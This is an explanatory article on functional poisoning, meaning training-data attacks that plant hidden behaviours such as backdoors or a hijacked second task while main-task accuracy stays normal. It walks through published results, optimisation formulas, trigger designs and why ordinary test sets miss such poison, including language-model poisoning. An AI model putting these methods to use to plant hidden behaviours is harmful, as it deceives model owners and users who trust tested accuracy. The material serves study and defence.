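# Functional poisoning: corrupting training data to add a hidden behaviour while the model keeps doing its job

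## What is functional poisoning?

Functional poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns an extra behaviour chosen by the attacker, while still doing its intended job about as well as it otherwise would. Other kinds of data poisoning aim to make the model worse at that job.

In *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) took a model that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, and trained it on a mixture of those photographs and disguised pictures of handwritten digits. The trained model sorted 89.2% of new photographs correctly, half a percentage point less than a model that had never seen the digits. An owner who gave it only photographs would see an ordinary photograph sorter. But it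 also identified 99% of new disguised digits correctly. Because the model can only answer with one of its ten class labels, the attacker assigns a label to each digit in advance. For example, "cat" in answer to a disguised digit might mean 3.

### Training, testing, and how outsiders' data gets in

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Instead of writing its rules by hand, developers collect examples with the right answers attached (the training set). A training procedure runs through these examples many times, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) so that the predicted labels come closer to the attached ones. The procedure has no way to check whether an attached label is correct, so if a picture of a 3 is labelled "cat", it adjusts the model towards answering "cat" for that picture.

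Success on the training set proves little, because a large network can memorise it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which networks fitted random labels without a single training error and then failed on new data. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training, the held-out test set, and measure accuracy on those. This shows how well the model handles inputs like the ones its owner collected, but little about how it handles others. Functional poisoning depends on those other inputs going untested. For example, the photograph sorter's test set contains photographs but no disguised digits, so testing doesn't reveal the sorter's second skill.

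Few model owners can afford to gather and label every training example in-house, so outsiders often have a way to corrupt the data. Many models learn from material scraped off the web. Some large image collections consist of links, and someone who takes over an expired link can change the picture behind it. IEEE Spectrum reported that Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and his coauthors calculated that in 2022 they could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two such collections, LAION-400M or COYO-700M, for $60. In a collection of 400 million images, 0.01% is 40,000. Datasets that developers buy from a vendor or download from an open repository carry a similar risk, since developers rarely inspect them item by item.

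Poisoned data can also come from users. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes how Microsoft's chatbot Tay, designed to learn language from the people who talked to it, learned offensive statements from them. Developers also tune language models to fit human judgements about which of two answers is better, and Zhao and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers tampered with those judgements. In federated learning, many participants train one shared model. Each participant keeps its data on its own machines and sends back only changes to the model's parameters, so a dishonest participant can train on any examples it chooses without the coordinator seeing them.

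### The measurements

The main task is what the model's owner trains it to do, and the auxiliary behaviour is what the attacker wants it to do in addition. In the digit case the main task is to tell ten kinds of object apart and the auxiliary behaviour is to tell ten digits apart. Three numbers then describe how the attack went:

- Main-task utility is performance on clean test data for the main task, compared with an unpoisoned model: 89.2% against 89.7%.
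- The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants: 99 disguised digits out of every 100.
- The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker supplied or altered: 10,000 disguised digits in a training set of 60,000 images make 17%.

The 17% comes from a smaller run of the same experiment. For their main result, Salem and colleagues used 40,000 disguised digits, about 44% of the training data if the other images are the usual 50,000 photographs. They then found that 10,000 gave the same attack success rate with a negligible difference in utility. Even 17% is a very large share for an outsider to slip into somebody else's training set, and far above the 0.01% that Tramèr's group priced at $60. The experiment shows that a model can learn both tasks, but it is weaker evidence that an outsider could add the second one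 unnoticed.

The poison rate also depends on whether the poisoned images are counted as a share of the whole training set or relative to the clean images alone. Ten thousand poisoned images added to fifty thousand clean ones give a rate of 17% by the first method and 20% by the second, so a reader comparing rates across papers has to check which denominator each paper uses.

For models that write text, "does what the attacker wants" needs a more flexible definition. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, give one that covers both cases. The attacker chooses a success function F, which assigns each of the model's outputs a score from 0 (failure) to 1 (success), and the attack success rate is the average of that score over n test inputs prepared by the attacker:

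attack success rate = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n

For a classifier, each score is either 0 or 1. For a model that an attacker has trained to slip insults into its summaries, F might be a graded measure of how insulting a summary is. Fendley and colleagues generalise main-task utility in the same way. They call it "clean performance", which is accuracy for a classifier and whatever score suits the task for other models.

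None of the three numbers means much alone. An attack success rate of 99% is more impressive for an attack on a model that classifies ten digits, where guessing would give 10%, than for an attack with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%. Raising the poison rate also increases attack success and lowers clean performance, though Fendley and colleagues note that beyond some point extra poison often adds little success. An attacker who wants to stay hidden looks for a poison rate at which success is already high and the damage to the main task is too small to notice.

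### A behaviour with several names

"Functional poisoning" is not a standard term. Most of the relevant research uses other names, mainly "integrity attack", "targeted attack", "backdoor attack" and "model hijacking", and researchers do not always distinguish between these in the same way.

The oldest distinction is between availability and integrity attacks, terms machine learning borrowed from computer security. An availability attack stops a system from doing its work. An integrity attack, as Cinà and colleagues define it, lets malicious activity evade detection "without compromising normal system operation". *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) tests both on the same kind of model, one that predicts which people in a social network are likely to become connected. The availability attack altered the network to worsen predictions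 across a whole test set, while the integrity attack altered it to raise or lower the predicted score of one chosen pair. To raise the score by adding links, the method tended to connect each member of the pair to the other's neighbours, so that the two appeared to belong to the same social circle.

Their integrity attack has a narrow target, but the quantity they optimised does not protect the predictions for everyone else. The label "integrity attack" therefore describes the attack's aim, and only a separate measurement of main-task utility can show whether the rest of the system still works.

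Zhao and colleagues sort poisoning attacks along seven dimensions, none of which has a class called "functional". The most useful dimension here is the attacker's goal, by which they divide attacks into untargeted, targeted and backdoor.

| Name in the literature | What the attacker wants | Class by goal in Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Availability or indiscriminate attack | More errors on the main task generally | Untargeted |
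| Integrity attack | Chosen outputs change while everything else works normally | Covers both targeted and backdoor |
| Targeted attack | Wrong answers on particular inputs, which the attacker need not modify | Targeted |
| Backdoor attack | A chosen response whenever the input contains a particular feature, the trigger | Backdoor |
| Model hijacking | A complete second task | No class of its own; backdoor is the nearest |

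Every attack below the first row can count as functional poisoning if the model still performs well on its main task. A targeted attack is the narrowest kind, since the extra behaviour may be one wrong answer to one photograph. A backdoor is more general because its trigger, such as a white square in the corner, works on any image the attacker adds it to. Hijacking is broader still, as the disguised digits share no common mark and the model has to give ten different answers depending on which digit each image hides. Salem and colleagues therefore treat a backdoor as a special case of hijacking in which the attacker's whole task is to give every input with the trigger the same label.

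Zhao and colleagues also sort attacks by whether they harm performance, robustness or fairness. Performance attacks lower accuracy, so they are not functional poisoning. The other two classes overlap with it. A robustness attack makes a model easier to fool with slightly altered inputs, and the survey cites one that does so while preserving normal performance. For fairness, it cites UnFair Trojan, a backdoor that makes a model's decisions differ more between demographic groups without reducing overall accuracy. A photograph sorter that also reads digits fits none of the three classes, because each class covers harm to a good property of the model, and the attacker's purpose here was to add a skill.

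Both lists omit privacy, which Cinà and colleagues name as a third security violation alongside integrity and availability. In a privacy violation, the attacker wants private information about the system, its users or its data. Poisoning a model so that it leaks part of its training set is an example.

Even the term "data poisoning" means different things in different papers. Salem and colleagues use it only for attacks that reduce accuracy, so they contrast it with hijacking, although their own attack works by adding poisoned data. Zhao and colleagues follow the wider and now common usage, in which data poisoning is any deliberate tampering with training data to change what a model learns. That definition includes hijacking a model through its training data.

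### Tampering with data or with the training itself

An attacker who can change only the training data has a harder job than one who runs the training. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker only supplies bad examples and the victim trains on them with the victim's own procedure, from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. In model poisoning, the attacker might, for instance, add a term to the quantity that training minimises, and may also alter the data.

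Model poisoning is a realistic worry wherever people download pretrained models or pay someone else to do the training. Cinà and colleagues describe the outsourced case, in which a customer without enough computing power sends a dataset to a third party and gets a model back. The customer can check the model's accuracy on separate validation data, but a functionally poisoned model passes that check. Cinà and colleagues count this as data poisoning. Zhao and colleagues instead put tampering with a model's parameters or structure in a separate category, model attacks, and mention "inserting hidden functionalities" there.

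The difference matters because in some well-known demonstrations of hidden behaviour, the attacker controlled training. These experiments show that a network can carry the behaviour without losing accuracy, but not how many bad examples an attacker would need to produce the same result in a training run they don't control. Fendley and colleagues point out that in many experiments limited to data poisoning, researchers still assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can rehearse the attack against it.

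### Similar names for other things

*Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a confusingly similar name, "functionality-preserving poisoning" or FunPoison, but the opposite aim. It is for people who publish code and do not want AI developers to train on it. The short fragments that FunPoison inserts into a program compile and run but do not change what the program does. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to a tenth of the functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, all 57,764 of the library's tests still passed.

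A model that trains on such code gets worse at programming. A small code-writing model solved 31% of programming problems at the first attempt before any further training, 38% after training on clean code, and only 20% when FunPoison had altered a tenth of the training code. When Xiao and colleagues put the same fragments, at the same rate, in branches of the code that never execute, the model again solved 38%, so the fragments' presence in the text was not enough to cause the harm. The altered programs still work, but the method is meant to damage the model's ability at its main task. That makes FunPoison an untargeted attack in the scheme of Zhao and colleagues, though here the owner of the data carries it out as a defence.

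*FuncPoison* (2025) has a similar name but describes a different attack, which targets the library of functions that cooperating AI agents in a self-driving system call while they run. Cinà and colleagues list the "functional trigger" as a type of backdoor trigger, but the term describes the form of the pattern that activates a backdoor, regardless of what the backdoor makes the model do.

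## How does it differ from poisoning that lowers accuracy?

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy gains from every error the model makes on its main task, but an attacker who wants to add a hidden behaviour needs the model to do that task well. If the owner sees a bad score, they will retrain or discard the model, and the hidden behaviour will be lost.

### The two objectives

Researchers express both goals in terms of loss, a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from those somebody wants. A classifier's loss on an example is high when the model gives the wanted label a low probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss on the training data.

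| | Accuracy-degrading attacker | Functional attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses poison P to | maximise L(V, θ(P)) | minimise L(A, θ(P)) |
| Must respect | the limits on P | the limits on P, and L(V, θ(P)) ≤ L(V, θ(∅)) + ε |
| Training produces | θ(P), the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ) | θ(P), the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ) |

The symbols have these meanings:

- D is the clean training data, P is the set of poisoned examples, and D ∪ P is the two together.
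- θ stands for the model's parameters. θ(P) is what training produces when the poison is P, and θ(∅) is what it produces with no poison.
- L(S, θ) is the average loss, on a set of examples S, of a model with parameters θ.
- V is a set of clean, correctly labelled examples of the main task. The attacker uses it as a stand-in for the owner's test set.
- A is a set of the attacker's inputs, each paired with the output the attacker wants. In the digit experiment, A would include disguised 3s paired with the label "cat".
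- ε is the largest rise in main-task loss that the attacker will accept.

The limits on P are usually a maximum poison rate and sometimes a cap on how visibly each example may change.

The left-hand column is close to the formula that Cinà and colleagues give for indiscriminate attacks. Published formulas for the right-hand column differ in how they treat the main task. For targeted and backdoor attacks, Cinà and colleagues minimise the sum of the two losses, which lets the attacker trade some main-task performance for a more successful attack. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) minimise only the loss on the one input under attack and rely on a small poison rate to leave other predictions unchanged.

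Both columns describe bilevel problems, in which one optimisation sits inside another. The attacker chooses P for its effect on θ(P), which exists only after the owner has trained on P, so the attacker has to anticipate the training. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) connects this to Stackelberg games, in which a leader (here the attacker) moves first, knowing that a follower (the training procedure) will make the best reply.

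Solving such a problem exactly would mean running a full training for every candidate P, which takes far too much computation for a large network. Attackers therefore approximate the solution, commonly by training a substitute model for a few steps, adjusting the poison a little, and repeating. Some functional attackers skip the optimisation. In a simple backdoor attack, they paste a fixed pattern onto some training images and change the labels, and the model learns to link the pattern to the new labels during ordinary training.

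The accuracy-degrading problem has an extra difficulty because, as Cinà and colleagues point out, its two levels conflict. Training lowers the loss on ordinary examples, while the attacker tries to raise it on examples of the same kind, so every clean example in D works against the attack. A functional attacker doesn't face this conflict, because the clean data teaches the main task, which the attacker also wants the model to perform.

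### What an ordinary test can reveal

The two attacks look different to a model's owner. Suppose a clean model scores 95% on 10,000 test images, making 500 errors. An accuracy-degrading attack might lower the score to 80%, adding 1,500 errors, while a functional attack might lower it to 94.8%, adding 20.

A test score is only an estimate, since a different set of 10,000 images would give a slightly different result. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

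√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022, or about 0.22 percentage points

The first attack lowers the score by nearly seventy standard errors, far more than chance would explain, while the second lowers it by less than one. The owner would need about 47,500 test images for a drop of 0.2 points to equal two standard errors. The actual half-point loss in the digit experiment is a little over one and a half standard errors if the test set held the usual 10,000 images.

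Testing a clean model and a suspect model on the same images gives a more sensitive comparison. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 300 of the images. If chance decided which one, their error counts would typically differ by about √300, or 17, so a gap of 20 would look ordinary. If there were only 40 such images, the typical gap would be about 6, and a gap of 20 would look suspicious. But an owner rarely has a clean version of the model for comparison, and two clean training runs with different random starting points also give slightly different scores.

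An ordinary test can reveal damage to the main task if the damage is large compared with the sampling error. But even if the owner could measure the 20 extra errors perfectly, they would learn nothing from them about a trigger or a second task.

Poisoning that lowers accuracy is also impractical for some attackers. Cinà and colleagues note that a dishonest company hired to train a model can't use it, because the customer would reject the model when it failed validation.

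### Both goals on one network

Experiments rarely pursue both goals with the same method, but Sun and colleagues did in their 2018 study of link prediction. They attacked DeepWalk and LINE, which turn each member of a network into a list of numbers. Members with similar lists count as likely to be connected. The attacker could add or delete links. To choose which, Sun and colleagues temporarily treated every possible link as a number between 0 and 1, calculated which changes would help the attacker most, and then made the strongest changes by adding or deleting whole links.

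The two attacks differed only in the quantity the attacker optimised. The integrity attack optimised the similarity of the chosen pair. The availability attack minimised the total similarity of pairs that really were linked minus the total for pairs that were not.

For the availability attack, Sun and colleagues hid 15% of a network's links and mixed them with an equal number of unlinked pairs. The attacker could not directly alter any of these pairs. They then measured average precision, which is 1 when every hidden link ranks above every unlinked pair and about 0.5 when the order is random. The table gives results for two networks of scientific papers that cite one another.

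| Network and method | No attack | 25 links added | 300 links added | 300 links deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, DeepWalk | 0.917 | 0.832 | 0.503 | 0.835 |
| Cora, LINE | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.766 | 0.861 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 0.940 | 0.810 | 0.433 | 0.832 |
| Citeseer, LINE | 0.938 | 0.912 | 0.570 | 0.880 |

Adding 300 chosen links to Citeseer, equal to about 4% of its 7,336 links, made DeepWalk's ranking worse than a random ranking. Adding 300 random links instead left its score at 0.942, so the damage came from which links were added.

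Sun and colleagues tested the integrity attack on 32 target pairs in each setting. Their method raised a pair's similarity much more than random changes did, but a simple rule that linked the pair to important members of the network worked about equally well. Against DeepWalk on Cora, random additions lowered a pair's similarity by as much as 0.8, and their method did little better.

They also tried a network of 1,000 researchers linked by joint papers. They cut the similarity between John Mitchell, who works on security, and Trevor Hastie, who works on machine learning, from 0.67 to 0.37 by deleting five links, none of them directly connected to either man. Two of the deleted links lay on the shortest path between the two men.

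Sun and colleagues did not report how the integrity attack affected other links. The 300 random additions suggest that a network can undergo many changes without losing overall accuracy. But an integrity attacker's changes are not random, and a new link to one member of the target pair probably also shifts that member's similarity to many others.

### What it costs to lower accuracy

A few hundred well-chosen links were enough to ruin link prediction, but deep image classifiers have been harder to ruin. The early indiscriminate attacks worked on much smaller models. The simplest kind, label flipping, gives some training inputs wrong labels without changing the inputs themselves. Random flips do far less damage than the best set of flips, but finding that set is computationally intractable, so attackers use shortcuts. Lu and colleagues later reported effective attacks on neural networks, using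 a method that produces tens of thousands of poisoned examples together instead of one at a time. In a survey published the same year, Cinà and colleagues still thought it unclear whether such attacks could seriously harm deep networks in practical settings, since many of them required control of a large part of the training set.

Much of the later work is about a narrower kind of attack that lowers accuracy, in which the attacker keeps the correct labels and alters existing images too slightly for people to notice. Some researchers reserve the term "availability attack" for this kind. As with FunPoison, the attacker often owns the data, as when someone posts their own photographs online.

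Accuracy falls sharply if every training image carries such changes. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared six published attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network reached 94.7% accuracy when trained on clean images, but only between 6% and 57% when trained on the altered ones.

To find out why, they took the changes alone, without the photographs underneath, and used a linear model, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, to sort them by class. Its accuracy was only 50% on the original photographs, but between 91% and 100% on the changes from four of the attacks. So the changes contained a very easy clue to the right label. A network trained on the altered images relies on this clue instead of learning to recognise a cat or a truck, so it fails on clean test images, which don't have the clue.

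Yu and colleagues then tested the explanation by making easily sorted noise without using a neural network. The noise took a few seconds to make and lowered accuracy to 13.5%, about as low as attacks that need hours of computation.

A shortcut of this kind is no longer enough once some of the training images are clean, because the network has to learn real features to classify those. When Yu and colleagues altered 80% of the images with their synthetic noise, the network scored 86.3%, compared with 86.5% for a network trained on the clean 20% alone. The altered images didn't help, but they did almost no harm. That is enough for a photographer who wants the pictures to be useless as training data, but not for an attacker who wants to break the model.

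Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, found the same weakness in seven earlier attacks and designed a new attack to overcome it. They first train a bad model on wrong labels. Then they alter the images, keeping the labels correct, so that training on a mixture of altered and clean images moves the parameters towards those of the bad model. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where clean training gave 94.1%.

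| Share of training images altered | Seven earlier attacks | Yu and Sakuma's attack |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 91.9–93.5% | 72.0% |
| 60% | 90.1–94.1% | 64.1% |
| 80% | 86.4–93.8% | 60.2% |
| 100% | 8.2–21.8% | 19.4% |

Yu and Sakuma's attack still has to poison a large share of the images. With 20% poisoned, the model kept 88.4% accuracy, and Yu and Sakuma treat 40% as the minimum. The attack also needs larger changes than usual, up to 25 steps on the 0–255 scale for each colour value. With a limit of 8 steps, poisoning 80% of the images lowered accuracy only to 90.9%.

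By comparison, Yu and Sakuma put the usual poison rate for backdoor and targeted attacks below 10%. Part of the gap comes from what the attacker is allowed to do, because an attacker who may use wrong labels or obviously strange images has more power than one whose changes must go unnoticed. But some functional attacks use more poison, such as the digit experiment, which had poison rates of 17% and 44%.

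### What it costs to change one answer

The easiest goal is to cause one wrong answer to one input. Xu and colleagues studied attackers who want a CIFAR-10 model to give one test photograph a particular wrong label. The attacker may slightly alter 500 training images, 1% of the total, without changing their labels. Xu and colleagues assume a very well-informed attacker who knows the clean data, the network's design and the training procedure.

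Their main method was gradient matching, which other researchers had introduced. A gradient here is the direction in which a training example pushes the model's parameters. The attacker works out which push would make the model call, say, a certain plane a bird, then alters the 500 pictures so that their combined push is in nearly the same direction.

Xu and colleagues tried this on 100 photographs of planes, pairing each photograph with each of the nine wrong labels and retraining the model eight times per pair. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average, but the success rate varied widely between pairs. It worked in all eight runs for 59% of the pairs, and in fewer than 40% of the runs for 17% of them.

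They suspected that photographs a model classifies easily are hard to poison. To measure ease, they trained 100 clean models from different random starting points and recorded each model's answer for each photograph after each of 40 passes through the data. They then calculated the share of each photograph's 4,000 answers that were right. Attacks on the 50 plane photographs with the highest share succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 94% for the 50 with the lowest.

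Success also depends on the poison rate. Against photographs of dogs, a 1% rate succeeded 99% of the time with easy targets and 96% with hard ones. At 0.1%, or 50 altered pictures, success fell to 66% for easy targets and 26% for hard ones. In another run, raising the rate from 1% to 5% increased success against hard targets only from 64% to 73%, so the difference between easy and hard targets remained.

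Success also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. For ships, the average success rate ranged from 67% to 93% depending on the label. Attackers who can choose their target or the wrong answer therefore have a much easier job than those who need a specific mistake.

Some of the "easy" targets are photographs that clean models already get wrong. Clean models labelled one picture of a car correctly less than 3% of the time, and attacks on it succeeded 99% of the time. Across all the classes, Xu and colleagues found 1,135 combinations out of 9,000 in which the clean model already gave the attacker's answer. They excluded these when they compared wrong labels, but some of the high success in their other results may be errors the model would have made anyway.

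Their measure also predicts less well for ordinary photographs than for extreme ones. In a random sample of 200 photographs of planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. On TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, the pattern did not hold, and some of the targets predicted to be easiest were the hardest to poison. The finding that success varies greatly between targets is well supported, but predicting which targets are vulnerable is still unreliable.

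### From one example to a whole group

An attack on one photograph fits the functional objective if A contains just that photograph and the wrong label. It barely counts as an extra behaviour, since the attacker can't use it on other inputs. It adds at most one error on the test set, which is 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 images, provided the poison leaves other predictions unchanged. Xu and colleagues assume this condition holds, since they report success rates for their targets but not the poisoned models' overall accuracy.

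The best-known early attack of this type comes from Shafahi and colleagues, in *Poison Frogs!* (2018), which Cinà and colleagues describe. It is for cases where the owner takes a network that someone else has trained and retrains only its last stage. The earlier stages, written φ, turn each image into a list of features. The attacker picks a target image z and an ordinary image x from the class that z should end up in, and then looks for a small change δ that minimises

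‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖²

This is the squared distance between the features of the altered image, x + δ, and those of the target, z. A human checker would approve x + δ because it still looks like x and its label is correct. But the last stage of the network receives features close to those of z. When the owner retrains that stage, it learns to give x's label to the region of feature space that contains z.

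The method avoids the bilevel problem only because φ stays fixed and the attacker knows it. If the owner trains the whole network from scratch, the features change and the collision may disappear. Even with fixed features, the attack succeeded against only 28% of easy targets and 1% of hard ones in tests by Xu and colleagues. A later attack designed to depend less on the exact features reached 95% and 50%.

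Cinà and colleagues report that Jagielski and colleagues extended targeted poisoning from single examples to subpopulations. The attacker chooses a group of similar inputs, either by matching characteristics or by using an algorithm to find clusters in feature space. The attacker then adds mislabelled examples from that group, or crafts them with an approximation that takes less computation than the full optimisation. The model misclassifies new members of the group, including ones the attacker has never seen, although success varies from group to group.

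The members of such a group are ordinary main-task inputs, so every success is also a main-task error. If the group makes up a share s of the test set, and the attack lowers accuracy within it from a₀ to a₁ without affecting anything else, overall accuracy falls by

s × (a₀ − a₁)

Suppose an attack targets a group of images that makes up 10 of the 10,000 in the test set, and it causes new errors on 9 of them. Accuracy falls by 0.09 percentage points, well inside the sampling error. If the group has 1,000 test images and the attack causes new errors on 900, accuracy falls by 9 points and the owner will notice. If the group makes up the whole test set, the attack is indiscriminate. A backdoor or a second task doesn't lower test accuracy in this way, because ordinary test images lack the trigger or disguise that its inputs carry.

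The method of attack doesn't determine the type of poisoning either. Yu and colleagues took synthetic noise designed to destroy accuracy and applied it to every training image in one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy on that class fell to 2.7%, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at 94.7%. If the classes are equally large in the test set, overall accuracy would be about 85.5%, which is a visible loss.

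They then did the same to 50 people in a face-recognition dataset of 10,575. The model recognised those 50 only 13.6% of the time, and everyone else more than 80% of the time. If each person has about the same number of photographs, the overall score would drop by roughly a third of a percentage point. The attacker does not choose what the model answers instead, so this is more a selective failure than a new behaviour, but it would look much like functional poisoning to the owner. Scoring each person separately would expose it, if each person had enough test photographs.

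An attack can also leave accuracy intact while damaging something else the owner needs. Cinà and colleagues mention "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slower to answer without increasing its errors. They class it as an availability attack because it stops the system from serving its users properly, but a test of accuracy alone would not detect the attack. *Deferred Poisoning*, by He, Tian and colleagues, aims to keep accuracy normal while adding a hidden weakness to noise, but accuracy held steady in only some of the experiments. One network stayed at 72% on TinyImageNet, while another fell from 89% to 75% on CIFAR-10.

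## Why can one model learn both behaviours?

Training adjusts a model to fit all of its examples, whoever supplied them. If the attacker's inputs differ from the owner's in a way the model can detect, some settings of its parameters may fit both sets of examples. A backdoor is the simplest case, because the difference is a mark on the input.

### BadNets

In an early demonstration, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017, *BadNets*) trained a small network to read handwritten digits. They copied some randomly chosen training images, added one bright pixel to the bottom right-hand corner of each copy, and gave the copies labels of their own choosing. The originals stayed in the training set, so it might contain a picture of a 7 labelled "7" and the same picture with the bright pixel, labelled "8".

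A model can get both pictures right only by using the corner, because otherwise it has to give them the same answer. Training lowers the loss on clean and poisoned examples together, so it moves the model towards using the corner. The poisoned images differ in handwriting but all have the same bright pixel, so a rule about the pixel fits them all.

Gu and colleagues tested all 90 ways of making a network misclassify one digit as another. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean network's, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of new images with the trigger pixel. They also trained a network to label any digit with the trigger as the next digit up. Its error rate was 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean ones, compared with 0.50% on clean images for a clean network. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the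 training set.

These attackers controlled the training, and in some runs Gu and colleagues had to change its settings before the network could fit the poisoned data. *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (Liao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker could add a backdoor just by supplying data. The attacker used faint patterns instead of a bright pixel and supplied about 1% of the training data. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, even when the attacker knew neither the original training data nor the network's design.

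Gu and colleagues also attacked a network that finds American traffic signs in photographs and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The trigger was a picture about the size of a sticky note, and the attacker wanted the network to classify stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
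|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The paper describes the loss of clean accuracy as less than 1%, but the bomb trigger reduced clean accuracy by 2.9 points. Every trigger also reduced accuracy on speed-limit signs, by 3.6 to 12 points. Gains on warning signs partly offset this loss in the average.

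To explain how a network could do both jobs, Gu and colleagues imagined three networks. One does the main task, another gives the attacker's answers, and a third detects the trigger and chooses between their answers. The attacker can't add networks to the owner's design, so a single network has to do all three jobs. The researchers found signs of this division. The digit networks had a few filters in their first layer that seemed to respond only to the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, but three groups of neurons near the end of the network were active, on average, only when the trigger was present.

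One of their later experiments suggests that the division was incomplete. They multiplied the weights leading into those three groups of neurons in a poisoned network, then retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. Multiplying by 100 lowered accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 30.8%, and on clean signs from 74.9% to 59.4%. If the neurons had been inactive on clean signs, accuracy on those signs should have stayed about the same.

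### A two-feature example

A much smaller model shows why clean accuracy can survive. Suppose each input has two features. The class feature, c, is +1 or −1 and decides the correct answer. The trigger feature, t, is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

score = w_c × c + w_t × t

The model answers "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" if it is below. With w_c = 1 and w_t = −3, it classifies every clean input correctly and every triggered input as negative.

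| Input | c | t | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean positive | +1 | 0 | 1 | Positive |
| Clean negative | −1 | 0 | −1 | Negative |
| Triggered positive | +1 | 1 | −2 | Negative |
| Triggered negative | −1 | 1 | −4 | Negative |

Many other weights would do the same. The main task needs w_c to be above zero, and the backdoor also needs w_c + w_t to be below zero.

Standard training of a linear model changes each weight in proportion to the value of the matching feature. Since t is 0 on every clean example, only the poisoned examples change w_t, however many clean ones there are. An ordinary test can't detect the value of w_t either, because each clean input gets the same score whether w_t is −3, 0 or 50.

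Now suppose that 5% of clean inputs have t = 1 by chance, and that the classes are equally common among them. The poisoned model calls all of these inputs negative. Half of them really are negative, so the model gets those right. The other half are positive, so 2.5% of all clean inputs now get the wrong answer. In general,

added clean error = probability that a clean input contains the trigger and belongs to a class other than the attacker's

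The model can still do its main task well if the trigger is rare in clean data, or if it appears mostly on inputs that should get the attacker's answer anyway. In their digit experiment, Gu and colleagues checked that the corner where they placed the bright trigger was dark in every clean image.

Overlap also increases the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs. Among 10,000 clean training examples, 250 are positive inputs with the trigger, correctly labelled positive. The attacker's examples have the same two feature values but are labelled negative. The model gives the same output for identical feature values, so it makes the fewest training errors by matching the label of the larger group. The attacker therefore needs more than 250 poisoned examples, or about 2.4% of the training set. With a million clean examples, the attacker would need more than 25,000. If the trigger never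 occurred in clean data, one poisoned example would be enough in this tiny model, provided that training continued until the model fitted every example.

### Excess capacity

The example works because the classifier has a weight that the main task doesn't use. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) generalises this idea to tasks with two classes. In the paper's notation, H is the set of rules a learner can choose from, which in the example is every possible pair of weights. D is the distribution of clean inputs, and h* is the correct rule, which the paper assumes belongs to H.

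They define memorisation capacity as the largest number k for which there are k non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs with the following property. For every way of assigning one label to each set, some rule in H

- gives every input in a set the label assigned to that set, and
- agrees with h* on clean inputs with probability 1.

This capacity is roughly the number of extra yes-or-no answers the learner can store, in any combination, without changing its answers on clean data. In the two-feature example, the weights (1, −3) classify the set of triggered positive inputs as negative, and the weights (1, 0) classify it as positive. Both pairs classify clean inputs correctly, so the capacity is at least 1.

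Their main theorems concern an attacker who chooses from a given family of triggers, none of which changes an input's correct label. Each trigger produces a set of inputs, such as all positive inputs with a bright pixel added. If the capacity is zero when only these sets count, no backdoor attack can succeed. If it is at least 1, some trigger works with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of poisoned examples reaches a constant multiple of

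(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the failure rate the attacker will tolerate on triggered inputs. VC(H) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of H, a standard measure of flexibility. It equals the largest number of inputs that rules in H can label in every possible combination. A capacity of k lets the attacker install k backdoors at once.

The formula does not include the amount of clean data, so the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not depend on it. If an attack needed 500 poisoned examples, they would make up 5% of a training set of 10,000 but only 0.05% of a training set of a million.

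This independence holds only if the trigger never occurs naturally. Manoj and Blum prove that an attack can succeed only if triggered inputs have zero probability in clean data. Their proof relies on a strict definition of success, which requires that the attacker can make both the clean error and the backdoor's failure rate as small as they like. The attack with 5% overlap fails by this definition, although a real attacker might accept a loss of 2.5 points.

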